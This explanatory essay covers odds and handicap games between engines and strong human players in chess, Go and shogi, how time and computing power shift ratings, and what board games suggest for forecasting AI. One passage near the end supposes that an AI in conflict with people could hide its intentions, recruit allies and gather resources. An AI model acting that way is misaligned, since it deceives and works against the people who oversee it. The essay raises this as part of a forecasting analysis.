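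Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, faced a much improved bot nine months later. He drew four and lost six of their ten games at 3+2. In the other four games, played at 8+3 and 10+5, he won one and drew three, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds with an hour or more for each game. He was 60, was rated 2473 and had advised IBM's team for Deep Blue's 1997 match with Kasparov. Leela was limited to 20,000 positions a move, which took about a second. According to VnExpress, Benjamin won the first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns. Kasparov had also beaten X3D Fritz from a closed position in 2003. Benjamin lost the fifth game after overlooking a tactic. In three of his five draws, he let the position repeat while he was winning or ahead in material, so the score understates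 how often he had the better position.

In the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman called Leela's draw in the last game a miracle. He also reported that Leela's limit was raised to 30,000 positions after the first three games, and that Leela outscored Benjamin from then on. He said this could be a coincidence, and it probably was, since the increase was little more than half a doubling.

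The match was also slightly fast for classical chess, as Blass (2024) pointed out. Each player got 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, or 90 minutes for 60 moves, less than the two hours FIDE required for rated classical games at Benjamin's level. Still, Benjamin had about 90 seconds a move and an extra knight against a machine that moved almost at once, and he won by a single point.

At 3+2, even the world's best players lose heavily with an extra knight. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 such games, without a win, before Nakamura played. Nakamura won one and drew two of his 16 games. He talked to his online audience throughout and had not prepared openings, so he might have done somewhat better in a formal match. Kaufman guessed that knight odds would be about even for Nakamura at 10+5.

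Nakamura then tried rook odds and still lost. He also had the first move in eight of the 14 games, an advantage the Leela team values at about 100 rating points in odds chess (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Pablo Restrepo, an amateur who posted in the same thread, played 14 games and drew five. In several of these he locked the pawns and shuffled his king for dozens of moves. Closed positions can still hold a machine to a draw, at least when the human starts a rook up.

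The queen-for-knight contest in March 2026 offered $300 to the first titled player to win a 30-game series. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in its first 300 games against strong players, at three minutes a game with almost no extra time per move. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second per move. Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz, had a losing first day but eventually won the prize. The next best result at that speed was 25–32 by Felix Xie, an international master. The human wins took more than 70 moves on average, because Leela closed the position and made its opponents work to turn their extra material into a win. A second contest, at two-knight odds and three minutes a game, opened on 21 March.

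A machine can be competitive even without its queen if the games are fast enough. In one-minute games against players rated over 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale, Leela played without its queen and won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. It also beat Ehlvest 3–1 at three minutes a game when he was 63. Rybka had given him only a pawn in 2007, though in much slower games.

### A rook down at classical speed

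The event in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 tested larger odds under stricter conditions. Nineteen players played two rounds at a chess club, supervised to prevent cheating, with prize money for wins and draws. Each had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds a move. Most worked out their moves on real boards and then entered them online. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on one graphics card.

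Leela played 31 games at rook odds against opponents with an average rating of 2166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. In terms of the formula above, the players gave up a winning position in at least 26 games (q = 84%) and lost 18 (r = 58%). Titled players rated 2150 or higher did little better, winning three of their 17 games and losing nine, despite having an extra rook and two hours. A few of the draws came from players who accepted an early repetition instead of playing on, but people at this level are still clearly a long way from perfect play at classical speed.

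Leela usually won in complicated positions, where its opponents had to solve one difficult problem after another and eventually missed something, often when short of time. They seldom made simple blunders. The players who beat Leela mostly did so by simplifying into an endgame.

Kaufman found that nobody won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, while some players lost with 90 to 92%. He concluded that winning with an extra rook takes near-perfection, which somewhat overstates how well a player must play. Lichess calculates accuracy from how each move affects a player's estimated chance of winning, which hardly changes while the player is far ahead. A player who stays a rook ahead will therefore score close to 100% even with many second-best moves.

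Leela played only seven games at the other handicaps. It gave a knight to the top-rated player, an international master rated 2463, and to another player rated 2081, and beat both. At two-knight odds, it won one game, drew three and lost one against weaker players. Kaufman's estimate that knight odds are fair for a grandmaster rated about 2600 is therefore largely a judgement based on his experience with the bots, supported by one win over a master and the earlier match with Benjamin.

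### What is the extra time worth?

Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with blitz games Leela had played at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50. A performance rating is the rating at which a player would be expected to get the observed score.

| Time control | Average opponent | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 3+2 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
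| 90+30 | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

Leela scored 75% in blitz, which corresponds to a rating 195 points above its opponents', and 71% in classical games, which corresponds to 155 points above. Adding these margins to the opponents' ratings gives ratings for Leela that are 588 points apart, and Kaufman concluded that extra time improves human play at rook odds by about 600 points. He compares this with a usual estimate of about 500.

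In a 60-move game, a time control of 90+30 gives a person 24 times as long as 3+2, or 4.6 doublings, the same ratio as between the classical and blitz games at Wijk aan Zee. A gain of 588 points is therefore almost 130 per doubling, about three times the 40 points estimated from Kasparov's simultaneous games. Nearly all the difference should come from the human side, because Leela played at roughly blitz speed in both sets of games.

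However, the two sets contain only 59 and 31 games. With so few games, the true difference could be anywhere from about 450 to 730 points, even if the comparison were otherwise sound.

The opponents are a bigger problem, because nobody played in both sets and the averages are nearly 550 points apart. Leela's performance rating at these odds rises with the strength of its opponents. Kaufman explains that Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly, and that weaker players accept the draw. Its performance rating was 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem and about 2210 in the other 14 games. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach about 2740 against classical opponents rated 2714, and the gap to blitz would be less than 200 points. Thirty-one games are too few to confirm or rule out such a long extrapolation.

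Several smaller differences probably exaggerate the gap too. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings, so Leela's performance in Jerusalem may have been better than 2321. The grandmasters in the blitz games mostly played casually online, without much preparation, while the players in Jerusalem had money at stake. Leela's hardware and search settings also changed over the months of blitz games.

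Liang's match avoids the problem of different opponents. He scored 20% in his ten games at 3+2 and 62.5% in the four slower ones, a difference of about 330 points for one or two doublings of time. Four games are far too few to measure the effect, but they also suggest that more time helps the human. Older figures suggest a smaller gain. In early 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the knight-odds bot at about 2700 on FIDE's scale in blitz and 2630 in rapid. The slowest blitz games in that sample were almost as long as the fastest rapid games, though, so one would expect only a modest difference.

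The gain from time is therefore probably several hundred points, but an estimate of 600 is too precise. This gain is easier to see in the handicaps that Kaufman considers roughly fair.

| Opponent | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | Queen | Rook |
| Strong grandmaster, about 2600 | Queen for knight | Knight |

For the start of the game, Kaufman now values a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8, counting the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. On that scale, the extra time is worth four points of material to the master and two to the grandmaster, but both still need a whole piece at classical speed. No player from the world's top ten appears to have tried knight odds in a classical match, so the fair handicap for them is unknown.

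Slow matches are rare for practical reasons. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because people make simple oversights at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bots would perform several hundred rating points lower in long games. But he said that titled players seldom agree to such games for a small prize, and that cheating is harder to detect when players have more time.

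### How the bots learned to give odds

An ordinary engine is poor at giving odds because it chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will play as well as it does. When it is a queen down, it evaluates every move as losing, so it scores a move that sets problems about the same as an exchange that makes the opponent's task easier. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a Lichess article, compares this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but wins no more often against someone who always plays rock than against anyone else.

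The first improvement was contempt, a setting that adjusts Leela's estimates of winning, drawing and losing as if its opponent were weaker. The knight-odds bot of early 2024 used a value of 450, roughly the rating advantage it assumed. This made it avoid exchanges and keep the position tense. Contempt worked less well when more pieces were missing, because the network had learned from normal games. Without its bishops, for example, Leela neglected weaknesses in its pawns that the bishops would normally cover.

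Later in 2024, the developers trained networks specifically for odds games. Members of the team describe the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a thread begun by Kaufman. They had an ordinary version of Leela start a piece down against networks trained to imitate human players, such as Maia. The two never switched sides, so the new network learned to expect strong play from one colour and human play from the other. Because training began from a network that was already strong, 100,000 to 500,000 games were enough.

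The matches against Navara and Liang give a rough estimate of the gain from odds training. At 3+2, Navara scored 75% in six games against the ordinary network with contempt, and Liang scored 20% in ten games against the odds-trained network, a difference of more than 400 rating points. The estimate is imprecise because the matches were short and the players were different, and Navara had prepared unusually carefully. More computing power is unlikely to explain the difference, because Navara's opponent ran on four top-end graphics cards and the odds-trained network needed to search fewer positions to find good moves.

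The next change was to the search. In ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, the program looks for the opponent's best reply as carefully as for its own best move. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a version that stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits. It then samples those replies in the proportions they had when it stopped, while it continues to improve its own moves.

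Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap. Its expected score is 0.6 if the opponent makes the natural reply, but only 0.1 after a less obvious one. In the first ten visits, the search tries the natural reply eight times and the other reply twice. With more visits, an ordinary search would find that the less obvious reply is much better for the opponent and try it almost every time, so the value of the trap would fall towards 0.1. Search-contempt keeps the proportions at eight to two, so the value of the trap is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the best quiet move is worth 0.3, Leela will set the trap.

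Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, deeper ordinary search made Leela worse at giving odds, because it found the refutations of its own traps and went back to playing like a normal engine. The developers had therefore limited it to about 800 positions a move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. With search-contempt, Leela kept improving as it searched more positions. If the percentages are treated as scores, going from 800 positions to 20,000 lowered Leela's rating by about 80 points with ordinary search and raised it by about 205 with search-contempt, or 44 for each doubling of positions.

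At 20,000 positions, the difference between the two methods was about 450 points. Search-contempt gained about 350 points when its search grew from 100 to 20,000 positions, so in this test a better model of the opponent helped more than seven doublings of search. Joshi reports a smaller gain against people, about 150 points for the online bots, which by then also had odds-trained networks.

More search still helps once the opponent has lost most of the extra material, because Leela no longer needs a trap and ordinary deep search becomes the best way to win. The bots now search more positions when the game is no longer objectively lost. They also mix some ordinary search with the frozen replies, because Leela can blunder if its model of the opponent is too weak. Even with this mixture, a long enough search eventually finds the replies that refute its own tricks, according to Kolby Mcgowan,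 who trains some of the networks.

Some of the improvement would probably carry over to engine opponents. A contributor to the Nakamura thread suggested that Leela's tricks would work less well against other engines. Kaufman replied that the side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges against anyone, since being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He conceded that the odds bots probably outperform normal engines by less when the opponent is a traditional engine.

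Fair handicaps have grown since Rybka mostly because engines have better evaluation and a better model of human errors, so the growth doesn't show how strength changes with search depth. Leela gave Benjamin a knight while searching 20,000 positions a move, about as many as the phone engine in Buenos Aires searched in a second in 2009.

### Handicap stones in Go

Lee Sedol's farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN, was the fairest recent test of handicap stones with a world-class player. In the first game, Lee took two stones but gave HanDol 7½ points of komi. He won in 92 moves after HanDol missed a capture. HanDol then won an even game and another with the two-stone handicap.

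Lee's two stones gave him a smaller lead than a usual two-stone handicap because he also paid komi, the roughly seven points White normally gets for moving second. Since komi makup for moving second, an extra move is worth about 14 points. A player who takes two stones and pays no komi starts about 21 points ahead, but Lee started only about 14 ahead. His one win and one loss are consistent with that being a fair handicap for him, but also with a fair handicap being much larger or smaller, especially since a single oversight decided the first game.

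Ke Jie, another top player, had already lost with two stones in January 2018, when he resigned after 77 moves against Fine Art, a program by the Chinese company Tencent. That was a single game, and there seems to be no comparable series of serious games at three stones for players of his strength. DeepMind said in 2017 that the AlphaGo version that beat Ke Jie was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. But it had measured this in games between the two versions, and a team member warned that the result might not apply to games against people.

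Before AlphaGo, professionals often guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. By the same arithmetic, three stones without komi are worth about 35 points and four about 49. The professionals had never played an opponent close to perfect, but results since then don't contradict their guesses. If a top professional is about even with current programs at two stones, and three or four would be enough against perfect play, programs have only a stone or two left to gain against people, though neither figure is well established.

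As in chess, the choice of opponent model affects how well a program plays when it gives a handicap. KataGo has a setting that makes it play as if it had up to eight times as many simulations as its opponent, which encourages it to complicate the game when it starts behind. But Pelrine exploited KataGo's blind spots to beat it even after giving it nine stones, so the handicap a program can give measures its lead only against people who play it in the ordinary way.

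### Piece odds in shogi

Shogi players have long used piece handicaps, which range from a lance, through a bishop and a rook, to several pieces. The removed piece leaves the game, so the opponent can't drop it on the board. No current program seems to have given a leading professional such a handicap in a well-documented match.

The chess results are a poor guide to handicap games in shogi. A chess player with an extra piece can exchange most of the others and reach a simple endgame, as Navara did. In shogi, captured pieces return to the board, so exchanges often make the position sharper. A shogi professional with an extra bishop might therefore find it harder to avoid complications than a chess grandmaster with an extra knight.

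## What do board games tell forecasters of AI?

Board games give forecasters something few other fields can, which is decades of ratings for machines that started at beginner level and ended up stronger than every human player. These ratings are good evidence that steady gains in strength went with exponentially more computing power. They are weaker evidence about how quickly AI will improve at other work, or how far it can surpass people, because both depend on how one measures performance and how many mistakes people make at the task.

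### Six decades of ratings and computing power

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the ratings of chess and Go programs with the computing power they ran on. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, and the Go comparison starts in 1990. The rating gain per doubling of computing power given below is calculated from the paper's results.

| | Chess | Go |
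|---|---|---|
| Data points | 31 | 104 |
| Rating gain with ten times the computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Rating gain per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Variation in ratings that computing power accounts for | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the fitted line, in points | 180 | 396 |

The near match between 242 and 246 is probably a coincidence, because points on the European Go Federation's scale are not equivalent to chess points. For Go, Thompson and his colleagues worked out each program's rank from its opponents and handicap stones, then converted the rank to points on that scale.

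The 88% also doesn't mean that hardware caused 88% of the progress in chess. Software improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power alone also attributes the gains from better software to computing power. The line would fit just as well if every tenfold increase in computing power had arrived with new software worth 120 points. Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' experiments to argue that computing power does improve performance. Those experiments are convincing, but they don't show how many of the 242 points came from hardware.

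The straight line is also surprising, because individual chess programs such as Stockfish 9 gain less and less from each doubling. Programmers probably kept the long-run trend straight by replacing engines whose gains were shrinking with new ones that made better use of bigger computers.

### How much of the progress was software?

One way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a good version of both tests, because he expected them to give different answers. The answers could differ because programmers design each engine for the computers of its day. In his example, a new engine might need only a hundredth of the old hardware to match an old engine, while the old engine might need 10,000 times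 the new hardware to match the new one.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tried Stockfish, a modern chess engine, on old hardware. He estimated that it could play at Deep Blue's level on a 1994 home computer, and that better software had cut the computation needed by a factor of about 100.

The reverse test was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That result fits any Stockfish lead above about 1,000 rating points. He then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, and found that the older version needed 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the processors he chose to represent a good home computer became about eight times as fast. Software progress was therefore equivalent to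 five doublings of computation and hardware progress to three, so hardware accounted for just under 40% of the total.

Hippke's own estimate that hardware accounts for 30 to 50% of progress comes from ratings. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points from eight times the computation, which is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list and 30% of the gap in Stockfish's own tests. But both gaps are between versions running on equal hardware, so they measure software progress alone. Adding the 189 points to each gap to get total progress lowers hardware's share to between 23 and 33%. All his games lasted about 30 seconds or less.

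The split may be different in slower games, where Stockfish 14 needed a larger multiple of Stockfish 17's thinking time to match it. This is the kind of adaptation Christiano had in mind.

Neural networks make it harder to separate hardware progress from software progress. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that KataGo plays like a strong amateur on one processor with a single simulation per move, a level that old Go programs can't reach even on large clusters. KataGo's developers needed modern hardware to train the network, but in a test that counts only the computation used during a game, the improvement looks like pure software progress.

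Software has mattered this much outside chess too. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran similar tests on programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Over two decades, better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware. A forecast based on hardware trends alone could therefore miss half the progress or more.

### Is a steady rise in Elo slow or fast?

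In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP. The mathematician I. J. Good had written that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Felten pointed out that chess ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time. This is only slightly faster than a straight line. Between T = 10 and T = 1,000, intelligence would increase about 300-fold, compared with 100-fold under linear growth.

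The argument depends on Elo being the right unit for output. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. In Thompson's data, chess programs gained about 38 points a year on average, which doubles the odds roughly every three years.

One can rerun Felten's calculation with odds instead of ratings. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by four, so the odds rise roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. If the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence to the power 0.6, intelligence grows as T^2.5, much faster than Felten's curve, but does not explode. With an exponent of 1, growth would be exponential, and with any higher exponent, intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. The exponent for training Hex programs was about 1.3. Nobody knows the exponent for designing AI systems,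 so we can't tell from the chess record whether an explosion is possible.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, analyses how the choice of measure affects such conclusions. In its model, two developers' computing power grows exponentially at different rates. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure that rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, as Elo has in the long run, the gap keeps growing.

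The table below applies this to chess. Two programs start level with a human champion. One doubles its computing power every year and the other every two years, and each doubling adds 73 points.

| Years | Faster program's rating lead | Faster program's points in 100 games against the champion | Slower program's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 364 | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| 20 | 729 | 99.98 | 98.5 |
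| 30 | 1,093 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The faster program seems to be pulling further ahead in the ratings, but the slower one seems to have caught up when both are judged by their results against the champion. The slower program is soon good enough for someone who only wants to beat champions, though the rating lead matters more in an engine tournament.

The same choice arises with AI systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of failing each step of a task. It then has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. Halving the error rate doubles that to 138 steps, but raises the success rate on a ten-step task only from 90% to 95%.

 

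A program's strength against a fixed opponent usually has a limit even in a game without draws, although Fogelson and colleagues write that it could rise arbitrarily. A perfect player's score is at most (1 + p)/2, where p is the share of winnable games in which the opponent errs, and this also applies to Go with a fractional komi. If the opponent errs in 90% of those games, no program can lead by more than about 510 Elo points. The limit is 1,320 points at 99.9%, and it disappears only if the opponent is certain to err.

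### Does the ceiling in chess apply to AI in general?

Sceptics of runaway AI often point out that extra intelligence eventually stops helping in chess. Two near-perfect players would draw almost every game, even if one were much cleverer. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* quotes ratings that put Magnus Carlsen about 700 points below Stockfish 14 but 1,750 above titotal, the keen amateur who wrote it. If other skills are similar, the best people may already have most of the ability that matters, and a superintelligent machine would gain little by becoming smarter.

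Draws between machines are poor evidence for this conclusion. Two perfect programs would draw with each other but could still beat Carlsen regularly, because his results depend on his own mistakes. The ratings also come from separate scales.

The usual reply is that real life leaves far more room above human level than board games do. In *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor notes that a person can easily draw with any machine at tic-tac-toe. The contributor argues that intelligence counts for more in chess because it has more possible moves and positions, and that the physical world has vastly more than chess. The contributor compares people's skill at real life to that of a four-year-old playing a third game of chess.

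The room for greater skill in a field depends on how often people make mistakes that a more capable system could avoid or exploit. A large number of possible outcomes is not enough. A thousand coin tosses can come out in far more ways than there are chess positions, yet nobody can predict them better than by guessing. Such mistakes are probably common in much of business, science and politics, but few fields have anything like a chess engine to measure how common.

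### Limits set by unpredictability

Some sceptics expect unpredictability to set the limit instead. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that errors accumulate as predictions reach further ahead, until more computation no longer helps. If nobody can foresee the consequences of a decision, greater intelligence won't improve it much.

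Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, with questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union. The tournament used Brier scores, on which 0 is perfect and guessing 50% every time earns 0.5. After the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The best forecasters, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

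This is good evidence that ordinary forecasters fall short of what is possible, but it doesn't show how far a machine could surpass the best forecasters. Sotala gives reasons to expect some improvement. According to research he cites, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can handle thousands of variables.

Weather forecasting shows that accuracy can keep improving for decades in a chaotic system. Thompson and colleagues found that the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power went with an improvement of about a third of a degree, so equal gains took repeated multiplying of computing power, as in chess. Better observations and models presumably contributed too.

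### Can intelligence make up for fewer resources?

A more intelligent AI might still lose to people who control far more resources. To illustrate this, titotal, who estimates his rating at about 1100, played Stockfish 14 at several handicaps.

| Stockfish gave | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|
| Queen | 90% |
| Two bishops | 50% |
| Rook | 2% |

He won nine of ten games at queen odds by avoiding big blunders and exchanging pieces whenever he could. At rook odds he lost about 20 games before getting a draw, and played about 30 more before winning one. A rook is worth only slightly less than two bishops, but it starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back much of the material.

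titotal concludes that at some level of disadvantage, no amount of intelligence is enough. That is true in chess, where even a perfect player cannot win with a bare king. But his games are a poor guide to where that level lies, because ordinary engines such as Stockfish are bad at giving odds. Several contributors to the LessWrong discussion made this objection, and Leela Chess Zero's odds-trained bots have since borne it out. At queen odds in blitz, they are about even with international masters rated some 1,300 points above titotal.

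A conflict with a real AI would differ from chess in ways that favour each side. The AI could hide its intentions, recruit allies and gather resources before anyone knew there was a contest. It could also act many times while people were deciding what to do, which turn-taking prevents in chess. But people might begin with a lead much larger than a queen, since the AI would depend on them for electricity and hardware. Chess can show that both intelligence and resources matter, but not how much of one makes up for the other in the real world.

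### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner to world champion. The first program that could play a full game dates from 1957, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts them as superhuman from Deep Blue's win in 1997. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used this history to question the idea that AI would pass quickly from ordinary human ability to genius. Backgammon had taken about two decades, and Go programs had also been improving gradually. She argued that if AI acquires many separate skills at this pace, its general ability should not improve much faster.

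Nine months after her article appeared, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, and within another 19 months it had beaten Ke Jie. Machines took 47 years to overtake the best Go players, counting from the first work on computer Go in 1970, which is longer than they took in chess. But they passed through the professional range in under two years. In chess, more than eight years separated Deep Blue's win from the last known human win under tournament conditions. A forecaster can therefore be right that machines take decades to cross the whole range of human skill and still be surprised by how quickly they cross the last part.

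New methods and much more hardware both contributed to the jump in Go programs' strength. Thompson and colleagues roughly estimate that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

Grace also considered why general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. She put the gain in chess at 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, and very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 points. The second estimate extrapolates a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence far beyond any observed brain size. She presents it as a possibility to investigate rather than a forecast.

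The width of the human range in chess is ambiguous because, as a reader of Grace's article noted, a beginner and a champion differ in training as well as talent. The four decades machines took to cross that range may therefore mostly reflect how much people can learn about chess, and the range among equally trained people could be much narrower.

Chess may also be atypical. One of Christiano's readers argued that researchers study it because it has a long, steady record, and that choosing problems this way favours those where progress was slow. In other fields, a single new method has solved a problem that earlier methods could not.

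### What games leave out

Chess, Go and shogi have fixed rules, both players see the whole position, and a program can calculate exactly what position a move will produce. Its evaluation of a position may be wrong, but it can calculate the position itself as accurately 20 plies ahead as one ply ahead. A model of a company or a war can be wrong about what each step will lead to. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it predicts all 20 steps of a plan correctly only about 36% of the time. More search then helps less unless the model also improves.

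Exact rules make training easier too. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and learn the correct result of each one within minutes. A company testing a new drug may wait years for one result. For these reasons, progress elsewhere could be slower than in games.

But fixed rules also limit the stronger side. A chess program cannot add a piece, change the objective or get better information. Outside games, a capable system may be able to do the equivalent of all three, so its advantage could have a higher limit or no fixed limit.

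The curve for extra thinking time seems to carry over in part to reasoning models, language models that work through a problem before answering. Fogelson and colleagues report in a July 2026 review that performance generally improves predictably with more computation per question, then shows diminishing returns. In one method, a model makes k attempts and a checker picks out any correct answer. The logarithm of the success rate is often close to a × k^b, with a and b both negative. If a model succeeds 10% of the time with one attempt and b is −0.5, its success rate is 32% with four attempts, 56% with 16, 75% with 64 and 87% with 256. The gains shrink partly because no score can exceed 100%, much as draws compress ratings in chess. But the review also cites sharply diminishing returns on METR's task lengths, which have no such limit. The studies it draws on date from 2023 to 2025, so the curve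 for the newest models could be steeper or flatter.
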